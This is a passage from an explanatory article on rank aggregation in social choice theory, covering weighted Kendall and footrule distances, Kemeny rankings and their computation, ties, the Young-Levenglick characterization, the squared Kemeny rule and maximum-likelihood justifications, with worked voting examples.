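Kemeny required the equation to hold for every order between R and T, while the weaker axiom requires it for at least one. With the weights 2 and 1, it holds for xzy and zxy, which are on the shorter route, but fails for yxz and yzx.

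Farnoud and Milenkovic prove that the distances satisfying these axioms are exactly the weighted Kendall distances. Swapping the items in positions j and j + 1 adds a non-negative weight that depends on j, and the distance between two orders is the smallest total weight of any sequence of swaps that turns one into the other. If the weight at position j is 0.9 to the power j − 1, swapping Melbourne and Vienna adds 1 and swapping Toronto and Calgary adds 0.9³, or about 0.73. The article prints 0.66, which is the value one position lower. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, only first place matters, and the consensus puts the item ranked first most often on top.

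The weights can change the result. Farnoud and Milenkovic give a profile of five ballots: adbc, adcb, bcad, dbca and cbda. Under the swap distance, the closest ranking is dbca, with a last. With weights of 1, 2/3 and 4/9, it is adbc, with a first. The total distance for adbc is then 9, slightly less than the 9⅑ for dbca. Two voters put a first and two put it last, but the decreasing weights make the first places count for more. However, adbc ranks a above both b and c, although a majority prefers each of them to a.

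They also prove that, with decreasing weights, if more than half of the voters put the same item first, so does the consensus, unless all the weights are zero. If a ranking puts that item lower, moving it to the top brings the ranking closer to each ballot in the majority by the distance between the old and new rankings. The move takes it further from any other ballot by at most the same amount. The total distance to the ballots therefore falls, so the old ranking was not the closest.

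With the weaker axioms, someone has to choose m − 1 weights for m items, whereas Kemeny's axioms leave nothing to choose. Farnoud and Milenkovic suggest basing the weights for search results on click rates, and those for elections on experiments that measure how people value different ranks. The distance is also harder to compute. For decreasing weights, their method moves each item to its final position in turn, starting with the top one, and takes time proportional to m². For arbitrary weights, their polynomial-time method is only guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true distance.

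### When the names matter

Neutrality is open to question too. Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada, while Melbourne and Vienna are on different continents, so one might count exchanging the second pair as a larger change, even if both exchanges were at the same position. Farnoud and Milenkovic propose a separate distance that allows swaps of any two items, neighbours or not, and gives less weight to swaps of similar ones. Suppose a swap has weight 1 within a country, 2 within a continent and 3 otherwise. The smallest total weight that turns Helsinki, Sydney, Vienna, Melbourne into Melbourne, Vienna, Helsinki, Sydney is then 6. One way to achieve it is to swap Helsinki with Sydney, then Melbourne with Sydney, then Vienna with Helsinki.

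Such a distance can preserve a pattern that the swap distance loses. Suppose a and c are items of one type, b and d are items of another, and the ballots are abcd, cbad and dacb. Every ballot has one item of each type in the top two places, but the closest ranking under the swap distance is acbd, which puts both items of the first type on top. If swaps cost 1 within a type and 2 across types, the closest ranking is abcd, which has one item of each type in the top two. However, the cost of a swap doesn't depend on the items' positions, and Farnoud and Milenkovic don't derive this distance from axioms.

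### A distance based on positions

In *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation* (1978), Wade Cook and Lawrence Seiford chose different axioms and reached a different unique distance. They represent a ranking by its priority vector, which lists the position of each item. Their distance is the sum of how far each item moves between the two rankings. For linear orders, this is Spearman's footrule. From xyz to zyx, x and z each move two places and y stays, for a total of 4.

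The footrule gives every swap of neighbours a distance of 2, since each moves two items by one place. It still isn't additive in Kemeny's sense. Three such swaps lead from xyz to zyx, and their distances add up to 6, but the direct distance is 4 because y moves away and comes back. Giving all swaps of neighbours the same distance is therefore necessary for additivity but not sufficient.

When all weights equal 1, the swap distance is at least half the footrule and at most the footrule, by a bound of Farnoud and Milenkovic. But the closest ranking to a profile is much easier to find with the footrule, because the distance an item adds in a given position depends only on where the voters placed that item, not on the rest of the consensus. For example, suppose three voters submit abc, three submit bac and five submit cba. For each item and each possible position, the table gives the total number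 of places between that position and the item's positions on the ballots.

| Item | In position 1 | In position 2 | In position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| b | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| c | 12 | 11 | 10 |

We now choose one number from each row and each column so that the sum is as small as possible. This is the assignment problem, as in giving workers one job each at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time, whereas finding the closest ranking under the Kemeny-Snell distance is NP-hard.

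The best choice in the table is c first, b second and a third, with a total of 12 + 3 + 9 = 24. But six of the eleven voters put c last. Majorities prefer b to a, b to c and a to c, so they form no cycle and give the ranking bac. This is also the closest ranking under the swap distance, with a total of 13 against 15 for cba. The footrule favours cba because it counts complete opposites as only 4 apart, no more than abc and bca, so the opposition between the five ballots with c on top and the rest counts for less. Easier computation is a practical reason to use the footrule, but it doesn't show that positions measure disagreement better than pairs do.

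### Beyond complete rankings

Kenneth Bogart extended Kemeny and Snell's approach in 1973 to partial orders, in which some pairs may not be compared. Cook and colleagues point out that Bogart's partial orders don't allow ties, so they include linear orders but not weak orders with ties. Bhattacharya and Gravel note that Bogart later dropped the transitivity requirement as well.

Cook and colleagues' distance, which allows both ties and missing comparisons, agrees with Bogart's on partial orders without ties. Its axioms include only a weak form of reducibility, for rankings that differ on a single pair. The case of two items shows why the extra axiom about deleting a tie is also needed. A tie and a missing comparison are both between ab and ba, and neutrality puts each exactly halfway, but this doesn't determine the distance between the tie and the missing comparison.

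A more recent paper, *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, proposes comparing rankings by the choices they lead to rather than pair by pair. It argues that in economics, preferences matter because of what people would choose. Switching from abc to bac changes a person's choice from two sets of options, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, while switching from abc to acb changes only the choice from {b, c}. A distance that counts changed choices can therefore give the top of the list more weight without anyone having to pick a weight for each position.

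## The consensus ranking as the smallest total distance

The Kemeny score of a ranking is the sum of its distances from all the ballots, and a Kemeny ranking is one with the smallest score. Kemeny called it the median, after the median of a set of numbers, which has the smallest total distance to them. He also considered minimizing the sum of squared distances. For now, suppose that neither the ballots nor the consensus can have ties, so that the swap distance is enough.

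Suppose four voters submit abc, three submit bca and two submit cab. With three items there are only six rankings to test.

| Ranking | 4 × distance to abc | 3 × distance to bca | 2 × distance to cab | Kemeny score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| bca | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| bac | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| cab | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| acb | 4 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| cba | 12 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

The Kemeny ranking is abc, and the optimal score is 10. Majority voting alone would not have produced a ranking, because the majority preferences form a cycle. The voters prefer a to b by 6 to 3, b to c by 7 to 2, and c to a by 5 to 4. The ranking abc follows the two larger majorities and overrides the smallest.

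### Counting votes instead of distances

Each voter who disagrees with the ranking on a pair adds one to its score, so we can compute the score from the pairwise votes alone. In this table, each entry is the number of voters who rank the row item above the column item.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 6 | 4 |
| b | 3 | – | 7 |
| c | 5 | 2 | – |

When the rows and columns are in the order abc, the entries above the diagonal count the votes that agree with abc, and they add up to 17. The entries below the diagonal count the votes that disagree, and they add up to 10, which is the score of abc. To score another ranking, we put the rows and columns in that order and add up the entries below the diagonal.

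The two halves always add up to 27 because nine voters each compare three pairs. Minimizing the disagreement is therefore the same as finding the order that maximizes the upper half. This is the linear ordering problem, which Kawashima and Sukegawa describe as a generalization of Kemeny's because its table can hold any non-negative weights, not only vote counts. The constant total also means that reversing a ranking changes its score from s to 27 − s, so the ranking furthest from the ballots is always the reverse of a Kemeny ranking, here cba with 17.

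### The score in terms of margins

Part of the score is unavoidable. On the pair a and b, the six voters who prefer a and the three who prefer b can't all get their way. A ranking with a above b disagrees with three voters. A ranking with b above a disagrees with six, which is the same three plus the margin of 3. In general, a pair adds the smaller of its two vote counts if the ranking follows the majority, and the smaller count plus the margin if it doesn't. An evenly split pair adds the same number either way. Summing over all pairs gives

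Kemeny score = (sum of the smaller vote counts) + (sum of the margins that the ranking overrides).

In *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, Madarasi (2026) proves the identity pair by pair in this way. In the example, the smaller counts are 3, 2 and 4, so the first term is 9.

| Ranking | Majorities overridden | Sum of their margins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | c over a | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
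| bca | a over b | 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| bac | a over b, c over a | 3 + 1 = 4 | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| cab | b over c | 5 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| acb | b over c, c over a | 5 + 1 = 6 | 9 + 6 = 15 |
| cba | a over b, b over c | 3 + 5 = 8 | 9 + 8 = 17 |

The ranking bac overrides two majorities but has a lower score than cab, which overrides only one, because the score depends on the margins of the overridden majorities, not their number. The related Slater rule counts every overridden majority equally, so abc, bca and cab tie in this profile.

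The first term depends only on the ballots, so it is a lower bound on the score of every ranking. A ranking reaches this bound if it overrides no majority, which is possible exactly when the majorities form no cycle. Muravyov (2013), in *Ordinal measurement, preference aggregation and interlaboratory comparisons*, states a stricter condition than necessary, which requires split votes to be transitive too. For example, with the two ballots bac and acb, the votes on a and b and on b and c are split, while both voters prefer a to c. The split votes aren't transitive, but abc overrides no majority and reaches the bound of 2.

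Cycles occur in real data. *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating* (Truchon, 2004) found 19 in the judges' rankings from 30 Olympic competitions, some involving as many as nine skaters. They were often among skaters in the middle of the field, where the judges seemed to disagree most.

### The cheapest way to break the cycles

The identity turns finding a Kemeny ranking into the weighted feedback arc set problem on the majority graph, with the margins as weights. If we write a ranking from left to right, the arcs that point left are the majorities it contradicts, and their total weight is the second term of the score.

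As in the unweighted case, minimizing the total weight of the left-pointing arcs also minimizes the weight that must be removed to break all the cycles. A ranking is therefore a Kemeny ranking exactly when its left-pointing arcs form a minimum-weight feedback arc set. In the nine-voter example, the arcs of the cycle have weights 3, 5 and 1, so the minimum-weight feedback arc set is the single arc of weight 1.

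Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, describes this task as reversing arcs instead of removing them. The two are not always equivalent, since removing all three arcs of a triangle leaves no cycle, but reversing them creates a cycle in the other direction. A set of minimum weight avoids this problem because it contains no unnecessary arcs.

If all margins are equal, a consensus ranking is one that overrides as few majorities as possible. Madarasi works out the case of three ballots that split 2 to 1 on every pair. Each pair then has one ballot in the minority and a margin of 1, so the score is the number of pairs plus the number of overridden majorities.

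The equivalence also works from graphs to ballots, with one restriction. The margins in a profile are all odd if the number of voters is odd and all even if it is even, because each margin is the number of voters minus twice the smaller count. According to a theorem of McGarvey and Debord, which Peters cites, this is the only restriction. Every graph with at most one arc between two items is the margin graph of some profile if its weights are all even, or if they are all odd and every pair has an arc. The number of voters needed is polynomial in the number of items and the size of the weights. A fast method for Kemeny's problem would therefore also solve the feedback arc set problem, which is why finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

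### Why small improvements can get stuck

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the order of only that pair, so it changes the score by exactly the margin between them. As Young and Levenglick point out, a Kemeny ranking therefore never puts an item directly below one that it beats, since swapping the two would lower the score. If the voters split evenly on two neighbours in a Kemeny ranking, swapping them gives another.

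This suggests starting with any ranking and swapping neighbours as long as the score falls. The method can fail in the nine-voter example. From cab, with a score of 14, the two possible swaps lead to acb with 15 and cba with 17, so the search stops there, although abc has a score of 10. The search also stops at bca, which has a score of 12 and neighbours at 13 and 17. In both rankings, each item beats the one directly below it. They override the majority only on the first and last items, and no single swap of neighbours can correct that.

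### Several rankings can be closest

With one ballot each for abc, bca and cab, all three margins are 1 and the smaller counts add up to 3. Each of the three ballots overrides one majority and scores 4. The other three rankings each override two and score 5. The three ballots are therefore all Kemeny rankings, and each item comes first in one of them.

The tie comes from the symmetry of the three ballots. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, the ballots turn into one another and the profile stays the same, so any method that treats the items alike and produces abc must also produce bca and cab. Young and Levenglick therefore define Kemeny's rule as one that returns a set of rankings, which usually has only one member.

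Rankings that tie for the smallest score can still agree on some positions. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021) gives the example of the ballots abcd, cadb and bcda. A majority prefers each of a, b and c to d, but those three form a cycle with equal margins. The Kemeny rankings are abcd, bcad and cabd, each with a score of 6. All three put d last, but each has a different item first.

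Two voters whose ballots differ always have more than one Kemeny ranking. Each pair on which they disagree adds 1 to every ranking's score, so a ranking's score rises above the minimum only if it contradicts them on a pair where they agree. Madarasi notes that the Kemeny rankings are exactly the linear orders that keep all the agreements. For the ballots abcd and badc, these are abcd, abdc, bacd and badc. If one ballot is the reverse of the other, the voters agree on no pair, so all m! rankings are optimal.

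Muravyov counted the Kemeny rankings of 3,600 randomly generated profiles, with 4 to 15 voters and 10, 15 or 20 items. Most had between 2 and 100. Nearly 10% had several hundred, and about 5% had close to a million or more. The highest count was 11,279,826, for a profile with four voters and 20 items.

Split votes explain such large numbers better than cycles do. One profile with four voters and 20 items had 447,614 Kemeny rankings even though it reached the lower bound, meaning that none of them overrode a majority. Four voters with random linear ballots split 2 to 2 on a given pair with probability 3/8, so on average about 71 of the 190 pairs among 20 items are tied. These pairs have no arc, so many items can change places without overriding a majority. Muravyov describes random ballots as a worst case, and voters with similar opinions would produce fewer split votes. Still, when a program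 reports a single Kemeny ranking, there may be others that order the items quite differently. Truchon proposed a "mean Kemeny ranking" to deal with this problem, but it doesn't always exist.

### Ties in the consensus when the ballots have none

Kemeny and Snell's distance also allows the consensus to contain ties, but these never lower the optimal score if all the ballots are linear orders. The distance counts 2 for a reversal and 1 for a half-reversal, so the scores of linear orders are double those above.

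A tie between a and b adds 1 to the distance from each linear ballot, while a strict order adds 0 if the ballot has the same order and 2 if it has the opposite one. Over the whole profile, the tie therefore adds the average of the two strict orders' totals.

Any ranking with ties can be turned into two linear orders by breaking all its ties according to some linear order or according to the reverse of that order. The tied ranking's score is exactly the average of the two resulting scores, so at least one of the two linear orders does as well or better. In the nine-voter example, putting a first and tying b with c gives a score of 6 + 10 + 9 = 25. Breaking the tie gives either abc, with a score of 20, or acb, with a score of 30.

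A tied ranking can share the lowest score only if both linear orders are optimal, however we choose them. For any two tied items, we can choose orders that make them neighbours. Both orders are optimal and rank the pair in opposite directions, so neither item can beat the other. Every tied pair must therefore have a margin of zero, which is impossible with an odd number of linear ballots.

For the symmetric ballots abc, bca and cab, Kemeny's rule returns three consensus rankings, the ballots themselves, each with a Kemeny-Snell score of 8. A three-way tie is the only ranking that treats the items equally, but it scores 9, the average of 8 for abc and 10 for its reverse, cba.

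### Ties in the ballots

If the ballots contain ties, a tied consensus can be strictly better than every linear order. Suppose p voters rank a above b, q voters rank b above a, and t voters tie them. Kawashima and Sukegawa give what the pair adds to the Kemeny-Snell score:

| Consensus | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| a above b | 2q + t |
| a and b tied | p + q |
| b above a | 2p + t |

Comparing the rows shows that a tie has a smaller total distance than either strict order when t is larger than the difference between p and q. For example, suppose two voters rank a above b, one ranks b above a, and two tie them. Ranking a above b gives a total distance of 4, tying them gives 3, and ranking b above a gives 6. With only these two items, the tie is the unique Kemeny ranking, even though more voters prefer a to b than the reverse.

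A theorem of Mirkin and Fenner leads to an interpretation in which "a is at least as high as b" and "b is at least as high as a" are separate proposals, and each passes if more than half of the voters accept it. Voters who tie the items accept both. In the example, the first proposal gets four votes out of five and the second gets three, so both pass and the items are tied.

With more items, the choices that minimize the distance for each pair may not combine into a ranking. Suppose one voter puts a above a tie of b and c, another puts a tie of a and b above c, and a third ties all three. Taken separately, the pairs are best served by tying a with b, tying b with c, and putting a above c, for a total distance of 3. No ranking can do this, because ties are transitive. The smallest total distance a ranking can achieve is 4, and each of the three ballots achieves it. This conflict resembles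 a Condorcet cycle, but it arises even though no two ballots put any pair in opposite orders.

Kawashima and Sukegawa prove a condition under which such conflicts can't prevent a tie. For each pair of items a and b, a ranking can put a above b, put b above a, or tie them. Their graph has a single arc from a to b if putting a above b adds less distance than either other option. It has arcs in both directions if a tie adds the least distance or if two of the three options share the minimum, and no arc if all three add the same distance. Two items are in the same component if one can travel along arcs from each to the other. If a tie adds no more distance than either strict order for every pair in a component, some Kemeny ranking ties the whole component. Under the same condition, every Kemeny ranking ties the pairs in the component for which a tie adds less distance than either strict order.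 In the three-voter example, all the items are in one component, but ranking a and c strictly adds less distance than tying them, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Allowing ties can also discard information that the ballots contain. Suppose three examiners agree that the order of four essays is abcd, but report only which essays pass. The strictest passes only a, the next passes a and b, and the most lenient passes a, b and c. Each ballot is then a weak order that ranks the passing essays above the failing ones, with ties within each group. Together the ballots determine the order abcd, but its Kemeny-Snell score is 8, while the middle examiner's ballot has a score of 6 and is the unique Kemeny ranking. For each pair of neighbouring essays, one examiner separates them and two tie them, so tying them adds less to the total distance.

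Mirkin and Fenner found this effect in a general form. They start from a ranking with several tied groups and make one ballot from each way of cutting it in two. For seven groups of equal size, the ballots cut after the third and fourth groups are among the Kemeny rankings, but the original ranking isn't. They conclude that Kemeny's rule needs to be used alongside more sensitive methods. The result in the examiners' case also depends on what the ties mean, since an examiner who passes both a and b hasn't judged them equally good. If we treat those pairs as missing comparisons, or require the consensus to be a linear order, the result is abcd.

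## Why minimise the sum: the case for the rule and against it

Kemeny's axioms determine the distance between two rankings, but not how to combine a ranking's distances to several ballots. According to Young and Levenglick, Kemeny proposed both the median, which minimizes the sum of the distances and now bears his name, and the mean, which minimizes the sum of their squares, but did not choose between them. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, also trace both rules to Kemeny's 1959 article and his book with Snell.

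The two rules can disagree on a small profile. Suppose again that three experts submit abc and two submit bca, with distance measured in swaps.

| Ranking | Distance to abc (3 experts) | Distance to bca (2 experts) | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| bac | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| bca | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The other three rankings have higher totals in both columns. The median is therefore abc and the mean is bac. The mean is only one swap away from every ballot, but it puts b first even though a majority prefers a to b and to c. Young and Levenglick chose the median because it always puts a Condorcet winner first, while the mean sometimes doesn't. Kemeny had not mentioned this advantage.

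### A majority that agrees gets its ranking

If more than half of the voters submit the same ranking R, then R is the only median. Each voter who submitted R is at distance 0 from R and d(R,S) from any other ranking S. For a voter with some other ballot B, the triangle inequality gives d(B,R) ≤ d(B,S) + d(S,R), so B is at most d(R,S) farther from R than from S. Since more than half of the voters are closer to R by the full d(R,S), R has a smaller total distance than S.

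The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so the same result holds for any other metric. It also shows that a minority can have no effect on the outcome. If 51 voters submit abcdef and 49 submit the reverse, the median is abcdef, as it would be if the 49 had not voted.

Whether the majority's power is a fault depends on what the rankings represent. Lederer and colleagues accept it as desirable in an election but call it disqualifying for a hotel website. If a user wants to sort hotels by 60% price, 30% reviews and 10% location, the median would sort them by price alone.

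### What squaring does for a minority

With only two different rankings in the profile, the effect of squaring is easy to calculate. Let the rankings disagree on d pairs and have weights w and 1 − w. A sensible consensus keeps everything they agree on, and departs from the first ranking on some number x of the disputed pairs, so it departs from the second on the other d − x. The two rules then minimize

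median: w·x + (1 − w)(d − x)

mean: w·x² + (1 − w)(d − x)².

The median's expression is linear in x, so its minimum is at an endpoint, which is x = 0 if w is more than ½. The mean's expression is a parabola with its minimum at x = (1 − w)d, which we round to a whole number. The mean therefore agrees with a ranking that has 30% of the weight on about 30% of the disputed pairs.

Lederer and colleagues tried this on six hotels in New Haven, ranked by price and by user score. The two rankings disagree on 10 pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the mean ranking agrees with the price ranking on 7 of those pairs and with the score ranking on the other 3. Compared with the price ranking, it moves the Graduate above La Quinta, the cheapest hotel, and moves Hotel Marcel and The Study above the Omni. Its weighted sum of squares is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21, compared with 30 for the price ranking.

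They also ranked 25 cities, with 40% of the weight on income per head, 30% on air quality and 30% on sunshine. No criterion has a majority of the weight, but the Kemeny ranking they print still starts with the twelve richest cities, in order of income except that Tokyo moves up two places. In the mean ranking, Zurich drops from third to tenth, since it is 23rd for sunshine, and Dubai, the sunniest city, rises from 11th to fifth.

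The mean gives minorities only limited protection. Lederer and colleagues prove that its distance from a ranking with a share α of the weight is at most √((1 − α)/α) times the maximum distance. The mean therefore cannot be the exact reverse of a ranking with more than half the weight, but the bound excludes nothing for smaller shares. With six items, the mean can be the exact reverse of a ranking with about 17% of the weight.

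Squaring the distances also means that the pairwise votes no longer determine the consensus. The two ballots abc and cba split evenly on every pair, and so do bac and cab. The median returns all six rankings for both profiles. The mean returns bac, acb, bca and cab for the first profile, and abc, bca, acb and cba for the second, so computing the mean requires the full ballots.

The median also has an advantage against strategic voting. Under Kemeny's rule, a voter who misreports can't move the consensus to a different ranking that lies between the old consensus and the voter's true ranking. Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont had proposed this property as a weak form of resistance to manipulation, and Lederer and colleagues show that the mean lacks it. Like the median, the mean is NP-hard to find.

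### The theorem of Young and Levenglick

Kemeny justified his distance with axioms, but Young and Levenglick thought that the properties of the voting rule matter more than those of the distance. They considered every rule that turns a profile of linear orders, from any number of voters, into a set of one or more linear orders. They asked for three properties:

- Neutrality: renaming the items on the ballots renames them in the consensus rankings in the same way.
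- Consistency: if two separate groups have at least one consensus ranking in common, the consensus rankings of the combined group are exactly the ones they have in common.
- The Condorcet property: if a majority prefers a to b, no consensus ranking has b directly above a. If the vote on a and b is tied, swapping them wherever they are neighbours in a consensus ranking gives another consensus ranking.

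Their theorem is that Kemeny's rule is the only rule with all three.

The Condorcet property implies that a Condorcet winner comes first, because it beats any item that could be directly above it. Kemeny's rule has this property because swapping two neighbours changes the score by their margin. The rule is also consistent, because a ranking's score for the combined group is the sum of its scores for the two groups. If a ranking minimizes both scores, it also minimizes the sum, and any ranking that fails to minimize one of them has a larger sum.

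Borda's method is neutral and consistent but can rank a Condorcet winner second, as it does with the five experts. Kawashima and Sukegawa note that few rules satisfy both consistency and Condorcet's criterion. By the theorem, only Kemeny's rule has all three properties, so anyone who insists on them must use it, however long it takes to compute.

Lederer and colleagues proved a parallel theorem for the mean in 2024. They keep neutrality and consistency but replace the Condorcet property with a proportionality condition: when there are only two rankings, the rule must divide the pairs they dispute in proportion to each ranking's weight. They also add continuity, which means that a large enough group can overrule any fixed opposition. The mean is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions, though they don't know whether neutrality or continuity is redundant. The choice between median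 and mean is largely a choice between following majorities and dividing influence in proportion to weight.

### How the proof works

Young and Levenglick first show that a rule with the three properties can depend only on the majority margins. Let P and P′ be profiles with the same margins, and let Q consist of the ballots of P, each reversed. In the combined profile P + Q every margin is zero, so we can swap neighbours freely and every ranking is a consensus ranking. The same is true of P′ + Q. If we split P + P′ + Q into P and P′ + Q, consistency gives the result for P. Splitting it into P′ and P + Q gives the result for P′, so the two results must be the same. Since margins don't depend on who cast which ballot, the rule must also treat all voters equally, which the theorem doesn't assume.

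The next case is three items. Any margins for which abc is a Kemeny ranking are a sum of multiples of four patterns. In three of them, one pair has a majority (a over b, b over c or a over c) and the other two are tied. The Condorcet property directly determines the consensus rankings for these three patterns. For example, if b beats c and a ties with both, the consensus rankings are abc, bac and bca.

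The remaining pattern is the cycle, with ballots abc, bca and cab. Neutrality allows three possible results: the ballots themselves, their reverses, or all six rankings. Suppose the result included the reverses, one of which is bac, and a fourth voter joined with the ballot bac. The consensus for that voter alone is bac, so by consistency the only consensus for all four voters would be bac. But in the combined profile b beats c by 3 to 1 and a ties with both, so the result must be abc, bac and bca, which is a contradiction. The result for the cycle must therefore be its three ballots, as under Kemeny's rule. By consistency, the two rules then agree on all sums of the four patterns.

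For four or more items, the proof treats the margins as coordinates of a point in space. Consistency implies that the region where a given ranking wins is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A flat boundary can therefore separate the regions of two rankings. For suitably chosen pairs of rankings, the three-item case shows that the boundary's equation gives equal weight to every pair of items the two rankings order differently, so the boundary is the set of points where the rankings have equal Kemeny scores. The last step shows that when several Kemeny rankings tie, the rule must include all of them.

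Young and Levenglick prove more than the theorem states. They weaken the Condorcet property to cover only items that tie with every other item, and find that just three rules remain: Kemeny's rule, the rule that reverses its rankings, and the rule that always returns every ranking.

### Two committees with the same winner

The theorem's consistency condition applies to whole rankings. Two committees can each produce the same winner under Kemeny's rule and still get a different winner when their votes are combined.

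| Committee | Ballots | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ten members | 4 abc, 3 bca, 3 cab | abc |
| Five members | 3 acb, 2 cab | acb |
| All fifteen together | 7 from a-first voters, 3 bca, 5 cab | cab |

Each committee on its own puts a first. Together they prefer c to a and c to b, each by 8 to 7, so c is the Condorcet winner. The theorem's consistency condition doesn't apply, because abc and acb are different rankings.

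Another theorem of Young and Levenglick shows that no rule that elects Condorcet winners can avoid this kind of reversal. A small example proves it for three items. Let six voters submit abc, bca and cab, two voters for each ranking. By the symmetry of the ballots, we can suppose that a is one of the rule's chosen winners. Now add three voters who submit acb, acb and cab, and among whom a is the Condorcet winner. Consistency about winners would make a the only winner for all nine. But the nine prefer c to a by 5 to 4 and c to b by 5 to 4, so the rule has to elect c.

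Young and Levenglick's version of the conflict requires the rule to elect every item that loses to no other, and it uses a tie. The usual version without ties uses 13 voters, but *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) shows that the conflict exists with fewer.

Young had also proved that the neutral rules that treat voters equally and are consistent about winners are exactly the scoring rules, which give points for positions as Borda's does. A committee that wants this consistency must therefore accept that a Condorcet winner sometimes loses. In the fifteen-member example, electing a would respect the agreement between the committees, but eight of the fifteen members prefer c to a. The agreement on first place also hides a disagreement about b and c, which the ten rank one way and the five the other. It is hard to call either outcome plainly wrong, and the theorem supports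 Kemeny's rule less for choosing one winner than for producing a full ranking.

### The most likely true ranking

Condorcet trusted majorities for a different reason. According to *Condorcet's theory of voting* (Young, 1990), he believed that one choice is objectively best for society, another second-best and so on, and that voters sometimes misjudge this order. The task is then to estimate the true order from their ballots.

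Suppose each voter orders each pair correctly with probability p, where p is more than ½, and that all these judgements are independent. Let N be the total number of judgements, which is the number of voters times the number of pairs. If the true ranking is T, and K is its Kemeny score, then K judgements are wrong and N − K are right. The probability of the observed ballots is

p^(N − K) × (1 − p)^K = p^N × ((1 − p)/p)^K.

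The first factor is the same for every T. Since (1 − p)/p is less than 1, the second factor is largest when K is smallest. The Kemeny ranking therefore makes the ballots most probable, whatever the value of p. If all rankings were equally likely beforehand, it is also the most likely true ranking.

Condorcet's own method for breaking cycles works consistently only for three items, according to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*. Young gave the correct general solution two centuries later, in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988).

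The most likely ranking can still have a probability below one half. Take the nine voters from earlier, with four ballots abc, three bca and two cab, and let p be 0.6. Each extra disagreement then multiplies a ranking's probability by 2/3. The Kemeny ranking abc, with a score of 10, is 2.25 times as likely as bca, with a score of 12, but its probability among all six rankings is only about 47%.

The most likely ranking also need not start with the item most likely to be best. With the five experts and p = 5/9, abc is the most likely ranking, but b is the item most likely to be best. The two rankings that start with b have a total probability of 44%, compared with 41% for the two that start with a. Borda's method picks b. Young made this point in a 1988 article against Condorcet, who claimed that a majority winner is always the most likely to be best.

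### Are the errors independent?

A voter who submits a ranking can't make independent errors on different pairs, because putting a above b and b above c forces the voter to put a above c. If the true order were abc and each pairwise judgement were independently correct with probability p, the three judgements would form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 24% for p = 0.6, whereas a ranking can never contain a cycle.

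The Mallows model (1957) removes this difficulty. It gives a ballot at swap distance d from the true ranking a probability proportional to φ^d, where φ is a number between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 every ballot matches the true ranking, and at φ = 1 all ballots are equally likely. With φ = (1 − p)/p, this is Condorcet's model with the cyclic answers excluded. The factor that makes the ballot probabilities add up to 1 is the same for every true ranking, because the distance doesn't depend on the items' names. The probability of a whole profile is therefore proportional to φ^K, and the Kemeny ranking is again the most likely.

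Unlike Condorcet's model, this one also plausibly makes voters more likely to order two items correctly when the items are further apart in the true ranking. For three items and φ = 2/3, a voter orders neighbouring items correctly 60% of the time, and the best and worst items correctly 66% of the time.

Neither model allows for voters who influence each other. Suppose the four voters who submitted abc copied it from the same newspaper. Their ballots then contain only one independent judgement. Counting it once leaves one ballot for abc, three for bca and two for cab, and the most likely ranking changes from abc to bca. Minimising the sum can't detect copying, so the strength of the statistical argument depends on the evidence that the voters judged separately.

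Equal accuracy is another strong assumption, and *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* replaces it with probabilities that vary. In the simplest case, each voter's accuracy is known. Each disagreement with a voter of accuracy p then multiplies the likelihood by (1 − p)/p, so we should minimise a sum that weights that voter's distance by log(p/(1 − p)). One voter who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

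The Mallows model can also describe people who are unsure of their own tastes, without assuming that the group has a true ranking. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah treat each ballot as the centre of a distribution over the rankings the voter might really want, and minimise the expected sum of distances. They prove that the Kemeny ranking of the submitted ballots does not always minimise this sum.

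The five experts with φ = 2/3 are an example. The three who submitted abc rank a just above b, so each of them really prefers a with probability 0.6. The two who submitted bca put c between b and a, so each of them really prefers b with probability 0.663. The expected number who prefer b to a is 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.663, or about 2.53 of the five. The best ranking is then bac, although the Kemeny ranking of the ballots is abc.

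### When a third item changes the order of two

Critics of Kemeny's rule can also cite the nine-voter profile, whose Kemeny ranking is abc. If b withdraws and no voter changes their mind about a or c, the order of a and c reverses, because voters prefer c to a by 5 to 4.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three items, a rule that always produces a ranking and respects unanimous preferences can't decide each pair from the votes on that pair alone, unless one voter dictates the result. Majority voting on pairs does decide each pair this way, which is how Condorcet cycles arise.

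Kemeny's rule does satisfy a weaker form of independence. If you delete everything above and below a block of consecutive items in a Kemeny ranking, the block is still a Kemeny ranking of its own items. If another order of the block had a lower score, using it in the full ranking would lower the full ranking's score too, since it wouldn't affect how the block's items compare with the rest. In the example, b was between a and c, so a and c alone weren't a block.

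The guarantee is useful to a hiring committee because, if the first choice declines the job or the committee removes the candidates at the bottom, it can keep the others in the same order. Young used the version for blocks of two items, together with several standard properties, to characterize Kemeny's rule in a second way.

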